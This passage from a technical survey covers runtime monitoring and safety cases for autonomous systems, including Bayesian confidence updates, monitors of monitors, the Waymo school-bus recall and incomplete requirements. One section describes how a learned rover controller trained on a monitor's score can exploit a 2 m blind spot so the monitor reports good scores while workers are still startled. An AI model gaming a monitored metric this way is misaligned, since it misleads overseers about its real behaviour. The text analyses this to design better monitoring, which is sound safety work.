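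The method assumes that windows are independent, but consecutive video frames aren't. A car parked for a minute in front of one clearly visible cone produces 60 successful windows, which raise belief from 0.77 to above 0.99. A minute on an empty road has the same effect, because frames without cones count as successes. Empty frames would be easy to exclude, but correcting for near-identical frames is harder, and Herd and colleagues leave that to future work.

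The simulator also gives the monitor the position of every cone, which no sensor on a real road can do. A deployed monitor would need another source for these positions, such as a second sensor or people who label a sample of recordings later.

### Ten taxi trips judged in different ways

In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) update a safety case with ordinary Bayesian statistics and calculate how a change in one component affects the risk of an accident. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with the help of a neural network. One safeguard disengages the network when it can no longer be trusted, for instance because the runway markings are hidden. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, so they estimate its reliability at 0.75. They set an indicator of no more than two failures in ten trips.

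Then the operators let the network stay engaged for longer to get aircraft off the runway faster. Over the next ten trips, the safeguard fails four times by its original definition. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition, because otherwise relaxing a safeguard would hide the evidence that it had weakened. The new estimate is (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 0.71.

Under the plain reading of UL 4600, these four failures breach the threshold and refute the claim. The method from the cone example, with the same assumption about the penalty, falls in between:

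| Method | Before | After four failures in ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| A breach refutes the claim | Claim stands | Claim is false |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Belief with penalty | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The strict reading is too harsh for a sample of ten trips. A safeguard that still worked exactly 75% of the time would fail three or more times in 47% of such samples, and each time the strict reading would lead us to reject a true claim. The Bayesian estimate allows for the small sample, but it also reacts slowly, and it would react even more slowly if it were based on 3,200 earlier tests instead of 32.

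The estimate becomes more useful when Denney and Pai put it into a model of how accidents happen. They also raise their estimate of how often the markings are hidden, from 5% to 6.7% of trips. Together, the two changes increase the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway by a factor of 1.49, but the official risk category remains "low". If the operators then relax the emergency braking, the probability rises to about 15 times its original value and exceeds the approved limit, possibly before any accident has occurred.

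People loosen one safeguard after another for good operational reasons, and each uneventful week makes the new practice look safe. Denney and Pai call this practical drift and compare it to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is above the limit. A monitor that counts only accidents would report nothing until the first accident.

The numbers are illustrative and slightly inconsistent. The calculation counts six successes for the safeguard but assumes that the markings were hidden only on the four trips when it failed. If it successfully disengaged the network on the other six, something must have triggered it then too. With ten occasions instead of four, the estimate for hidden markings would be 9.5%, and the increase in risk would be larger. For the result to be meaningful, someone must first define what counts as an occasion.

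Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, avoid numerical confidence altogether. Before deployment, they go through each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in the GSN diagram and ask what could happen in service that would undermine it. Each answer becomes something to monitor, with a trigger:

| What could undermine the case | Trigger |
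|---|---|
| The detector does worse than in testing | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The car runs different software from the software the engineers assessed | A version that nobody approved |
| The camera goes out of adjustment | More than six months since calibration |
| The surroundings differ from those in the tests | Images outside the range of the test images |

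Most of these require paperwork or a version check rather than a formula over a trace. They cover ways a safety case can fail that a monitor of distances and speeds would not detect.

In this method, a trigger challenges the claim rather than refuting it, and the engineers must either rebut the challenge or act on it. They might rebut a rise in missed pedestrians by showing that a second sensor detected the same people. If they can't, they might lower the speed limit, keep the vehicles out of certain areas or ground the fleet. This is closer to how people reason about evidence, and it suits claims that can't be measured by counting. Its weakness is that a team under pressure can always find a rebuttal. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow rebuttals on grounds such as "unusual weather, unlikely to recur", but a file with thirty such entries would itself be a sign of practical drift.

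### Reopening a claim when confidence falls

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that would connect these pieces throughout a system's life. Before deployment, engineers prove properties of a model of the system, attach the proofs to claims in a GSN diagram, and tag claims that need evidence from operation. During operation, one kind of monitor checks assumptions about sensors and control, and another tracks a confidence score for each claim. If the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim and marks it for review.

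After a software update or a persistent alert, the engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each claim has an estimate of the effort needed to reproduce its evidence, so a program can rerun the easy proofs while people concentrate on the laborious or critical ones.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their framework that operates before deployment. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one level and halts when it passes a second. A plug-in rewrites the matching part of the safety case when results from one of their two verification tools change, but engineers still have to link the other tool's results by hand. The monitors, the confidence scores and the reopening of claims exist only as a design, and the framework doesn't specify how to calculate the scores.

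That omission matters because a threshold of 0.95 means different things for different scores. The cone claim would pass on its test results, with a score of 0.956, but fail as soon as the engineers added uncertainty. With the Bayesian estimate, the same claim could go through several bad seconds without being reopened. Engineers would therefore have to choose the formula and threshold together, and test them on recorded runs to see how often true claims are reopened.

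### Monitors of monitors

An argument that relies on SPIs can be challenged because the indicators may miss something, the analysts may fall behind, or the response may not work. Ratiu and colleagues wrote out this argument, listed 11 challenges to it, and proposed eight further monitors, which they call meta-SPIs, to detect when a challenge has come true.

Two of the monitors detect failures that lower-level indicators didn't predict. If the rover hits someone and no indicator lower in the safety case had been breached beforehand, the engineers need better leading indicators. The same applies if an indicator for a high-level claim is breached while all those beneath it are satisfied. Another monitor checks whether an indicator is breached again before anyone has finished analysing the last breach, which is a sign that the team is overloaded. Others detect when analysts can't find a cause,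 when a fix hasn't stopped the breaches, or when a restriction on the fleet has made no difference.

These checks take little effort because they need only a log of breaches, investigations and fixes. They would also have caught problems that no sensor can measure, such as an engineer's backlog. Ratiu and colleagues present them as a starting point and have not yet tried them on a real fleet. The most important check detects missing indicators only after a loss.

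Engineers can find broken monitors earlier, before anyone is hurt, by testing them. Before a shift, someone could wheel a dummy into the rover's path, or feed a recorded miss into the software, and check that the right indicator responds.

### What a quiet monitor supports

Suppose the rover goes a month and 200 encounters without breaching any of its indicators. By the rule of three, the monitor would probably report violations in fewer than 1.5% of encounters. If tests show that the monitor catches only half of all violations, the upper limit on the true rate is 3%. If nobody has measured how many it catches, we can't use the month's data to set a limit on the true rate.

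The conditions of the encounters matter as much as their number. If only five of the 200 encounters took place in rain, the record supports the claim about dry days but adds almost nothing to the claim about wet ones. The safety case should therefore report the verdicts together with the number of encounters, the weather and light in which they took place, and the software version. A frame without cones or an hour without people should not count toward either the exposure or the verdicts.

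Failure-free operation can be much stronger evidence when it follows good assurance work. *Assurance cases*, a page from the research institute SRI, describes a result by Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Peter Bishop. If work before deployment justifies 90% confidence that a system has no faults, and the system then handles m demands without failing, people can be reasonably confident that it will survive another 10 × m. Without that prior confidence, they can barely expect it to survive another m. In the worst case, the probability of surviving the 10 × m demands is about 93%, provided that they are independent and of the same kind as before.

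This could apply to the rover's braking logic, which is small enough to verify. After 200 encounters without a failure, its engineers would have grounds to expect 2,000 more. It can't apply to the cone detector, which the engineers already know has faults because it missed 106 cones in testing. For the detector, a month without alarms shows at most that it didn't miss too many of the cones it encountered, and only if the monitor could detect the misses.

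## When the goals themselves are incomplete or wrong

The rover could meet every goal for a year, with monitors that never make a mistake, and still park in front of the site's fire exit every evening because nobody wrote a goal about fire exits. More data and better sensors wouldn't reveal the problem, because they only help to check the existing goals.

Jackson's formula, D, S ⊨ R, helps to sort such faults. Engineers can prove that the domain assumptions and the specification guarantee the requirement, and the machine can still do harm if R isn't what people need or if D is false. At least five kinds of fault can leave a monitor reporting "satisfied":

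| Fault | Rover example | Why the monitor reports "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | It parks in front of a fire exit | No goal mentions exits |
| False assumption | It drives down a ramp on which it can slow at only 1 m/s² | The monitor calculates the stopping distance with 2 m/s² |
| Wrong threshold | It passes 0.9 m from a worker carrying a long plank, who turns round and hits it | The limit is 0.8 m |
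| Misleading measure | It fails to detect people, so it rarely brakes for them | The monitor treats hard braking as the sign of danger |
| Unobservable property | Workers climb over scaffolding to avoid its route | No sensor on the rover can detect this |

The missing requirement, the wrong threshold and the misleading measure are all errors in R. The false assumption is an error in D. With the unobservable property, the engineers may have written R correctly, but the rover receives no signal that depends on it. (Perception errors are a separate problem, because there the goal can be right while the reading is wrong.)

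Of these faults, the rover is most likely to detect the false assumption by itself, because its software can compare the actual deceleration with the assumed 2 m/s² each time it brakes. For the other faults, a person usually has to notice that something is wrong, and often that person doesn't work for the manufacturer.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

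Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road.

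In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo identified the case through "field monitoring", which the recall report doesn't describe. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that clearing the road no longer took priority over staying stopped. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

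People outside the company also noticed. A media report about a car in Atlanta prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought other cases were very likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by late November, according to an email from the regulator to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Cameras on the buses had recorded them.

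The public records don't show which goals Waymo's cars were monitoring, but the case illustrates how a car can meet a set of reasonable goals and still commit a breach. If a car had only two goals, to avoid collisions and not to block priority vehicles, driving past the bus would satisfy both. By Waymo's account, the fault combined a wrong prediction about the traffic with the wrong priority between two sensible aims.

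The fix did not end the incidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The board hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

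This looks like a different fault from the one in the recall. Anyone who lets a car act on a remote assistant's answer assumes the answer is right, and that assumption belongs in D. A monitor that used the same answer to decide whether the signals were on would have reported "satisfied", but the bus's own cameras didn't depend on that answer.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. After the November update, Waymo said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers pass stopped buses often enough that a fleet could meet a threshold of "better than human drivers" and still break the law regularly.

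In November 2026, the regulator opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

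That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with how Waymo first learned of each incident and how it monitors whether its cars obey signals on buses.

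The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its cars are breaking road rules. A company could decide in advance, for example, to suspend service near schools after a second confirmed violation. It would then not have to judge under commercial pressure whether 12 citations without a collision were serious enough to justify a suspension.

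### Assumptions behind published guarantees

The survey by Li and colleagues gives some idea of which assumptions researchers write down. It covers 43 papers on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, all from 2014 to 2024. Li and colleagues searched by keyword and kept papers with explicit guarantees. They extracted each assumption a guarantee depended on, including implicit ones, but left out unfalsifiable assumptions such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

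They sorted the assumptions into four categories. The shares below are out of 637 labels, because one assumption can have several. The examples apply the categories to the rover:

| Category | Share | Rover example | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations of motion match the real rover | Compare predicted and actual movement |
| External constraints | 19.0% | People move at no more than 2 m/s | Measure the speed of the people it detects |
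| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes can slow it at 2 m/s² | Measure deceleration whenever it brakes |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | The detector finds 95% of people | Use a second sensor, or have people label recordings later |

The smallest category of assumptions covers sensing and perception, and it is also the hardest for a machine to check by itself. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even though many of the systems contained such networks.

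Li and colleagues say that researchers rarely specify assumptions in a precise and testable form, but they didn't count how many of the 423 assumptions anyone had tested or how many a monitor could check. Their data suggest that many would be simple to write as predicates, since most need only variables, arithmetic and basic logic, and temporal logics account for just 3% of the formal language features. However, a machine may not be able to measure the quantities involved.

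One of their examples is a safety proof that holds only if at most k measurements go missing in any window of m. This condition is easy to monitor. With k = 2 and m = 10, the rover's monitor would count missing range readings over each second. If three were missing within a second, it would report that the proof no longer applies, even if the rover were still far from everything.

The gaps may be smaller in practice than the papers suggest, because authors often omit assumptions to save space. The broadest label, "system abstraction", may also include some assumptions about sensors. Li and colleagues excluded research on how people interact with machines, which partly explains why they found so few assumptions about human behaviour. An assumption about a remote assistant's reliability would have belonged to that category.

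### Training on the score that a monitor checks

Chan and colleagues generate reward functions for training using the same kind of utility functions that monitors evaluate during operation. This saves work and keeps training and monitoring consistent, but it makes a high monitoring score weaker evidence that the machine behaves well.

The earlier score for not startling people is higher the more slowly the rover passes anyone within 2 m. If the engineers designed the controller without using this score, a high average would be reasonable evidence that the rover rarely startles people. But a controller trained to maximise the score while delivering tools quickly may learn to pass at 2.1 m and full speed. The monitor then has no close passes to score, even though the rover startles the workers as much as before.

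Suppose the engineers train 1,000 versions of the controller, all with a true quality of 0.70, and each version's score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.86. If the error were random noise in that one test, the same version would score about 0.70 on a second test. But if the version scores well because it exploits a blind spot, such as the 2 m cut-off, the monitor will report about 0.86 every day, and a long record of these scores will show only that the blind spot is stable.

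Safety goals still belong in training, since a rover that learns to keep its distance is safer than one that doesn't. The damage depends on the gap between the measure and what matters. If an accurate sensor measures the distance to every object, a rover trained to stay 0.8 m away does stay 0.8 m away, but the gap is much larger for the startling score.

One remedy is to hold some goals out of training. The engineers could record how often workers step back or turn suddenly as the rover passes, and never include this in the reward. The measure stays independent only while nobody uses it to choose between versions of the rover. If the engineers pick the best of 20 versions by a held-out score with the same errors as before, the score will overstate the chosen version's quality by about 0.09 on average.

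Held-out goals don't help if they rely on the same faulty sensor as the training goals. If the reward depends on the rover's camera, training may favour routes on which the detector misses people, because the rover then slows down less often. The same error would inflate the scores on every goal that uses the camera, including the held-out ones. A fixed camera on a pole could measure the distances between the rover and people independently, as the cameras on Austin's buses recorded violations without relying on Waymo's software.

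Outside reviewers can also question the choice of goals, which extra sensors cannot do. A reviewer who talks to the crew might learn about the scaffolding detour in an afternoon. But reviewers need access to the raw recordings as well as the scores, or they will miss the same problems the scores miss.

### Working back from failures to requirements

Obstacle analysis finds only the obstacles the analyst thinks of. REAL, the framework that Bennaceur and colleagues tested on the automated braking system, instead uses a search program to find failures and then traces them to D, S or R.

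The engineers first write a grammar that lists the possible actors, surroundings and behaviours. An evolutionary search combines them into scenarios, runs each in a simulator, and favours those in which the car crashes, brakes late or brakes for no reason. The engineers discard failures that occur only in unrealistic or out-of-scope conditions and group the rest into obstacles. In the braking example, the obstacles were small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and fog.

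The engineers then repair the system and test it again. Bennaceur and colleagues tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but braking was still late at short distances |
| Train on 1,000 more examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Train on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
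| Brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking with the larger detector to its extra processing time. This seems doubtful, because the extra time was only 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 cm. The samples are also small, so two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. Braking at 30% confidence probably also causes more needless braking, but they give no figure for that.

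The study doesn't separate the effect of REAL from that of ordinary repairs such as retraining, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. It also didn't compare REAL with another requirements process, and no real stakeholders took part. The framework adds a record of why each repair was necessary, which engineers can attach to the goal model and the safety case.

The choice of which failures to discard deserves as much scrutiny as the repairs. Bennaceur and colleagues counted failures in 50% fog as genuine, but not those in extreme fog. That may be right, but a team could dismiss almost any failure by declaring its conditions out of scope.

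The search also finds only violations of written goals, in scenarios that the grammar can produce. It could have found the school-bus fault only if the grammar had included school buses and somebody had already written a goal of staying stopped. To find missing requirements, engineers need complaints, incident reports and conversations with the people the machine affects.

### Drafting formal goals with language models

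Much of what those people know is written in ordinary text, such as site rules, traffic law and letters of complaint. Language models can turn this text into draft formulas. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also suggests using them to point out missing assumptions and contradictions, as assistants rather than authorities. It recommends checking every draft for correct syntax, consistent types and satisfiability (whether any behaviour could meet it). Each draft should also be traceable to a system requirement and agree with the system's observed behaviour.

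Suppose a model drafts a formula for "slow down within two seconds of coming close to an object". The correct version is G(d < 1.0 ⇒ F[0,2] v ≤ 0.5). Two wrong drafts would pass the checks on syntax, types and satisfiability:

| Draft | What it requires | How recordings expose it |
|---|---|---|
| G(d < 1.0 ∧ F[0,2] v ≤ 0.5) | The rover is always within 1.0 m of something | A good run violates it |
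| F[0,2] (d < 1.0 ⇒ v ≤ 0.5) | At some moment in the first two seconds, the rover is slow or not close to anything | A bad run satisfies it |

The earlier trace of the rover passing the bricks reveals the flaw in the first draft, because the rover starts 2.0 m away. To find the flaw in the second, the engineers need a run in which the rover starts far from the bricks and then fails to slow down, so testing only good runs would not reveal it. Engineers can also have a program generate short traces on which two candidate formulas give different results, and ask the site manager which traces are acceptable, which the manager can answer without reading any logic.

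These checks are necessary even with an accurate model, because a system has many goals. If a model drafted each formula correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, a set of 40 formulas would have only a 13% chance of having no errors. A second model can review the drafts, but it may make the same mistake as the first on an ambiguous sentence.

Judging goals by how well they match observed behaviour is also risky when that behaviour is wrong. A model that drafts goals from recordings of cars that stop for a school bus and then drive on could produce a formula that permits this. Someone first has to mark those recordings as violations, because the cars' own software may not.
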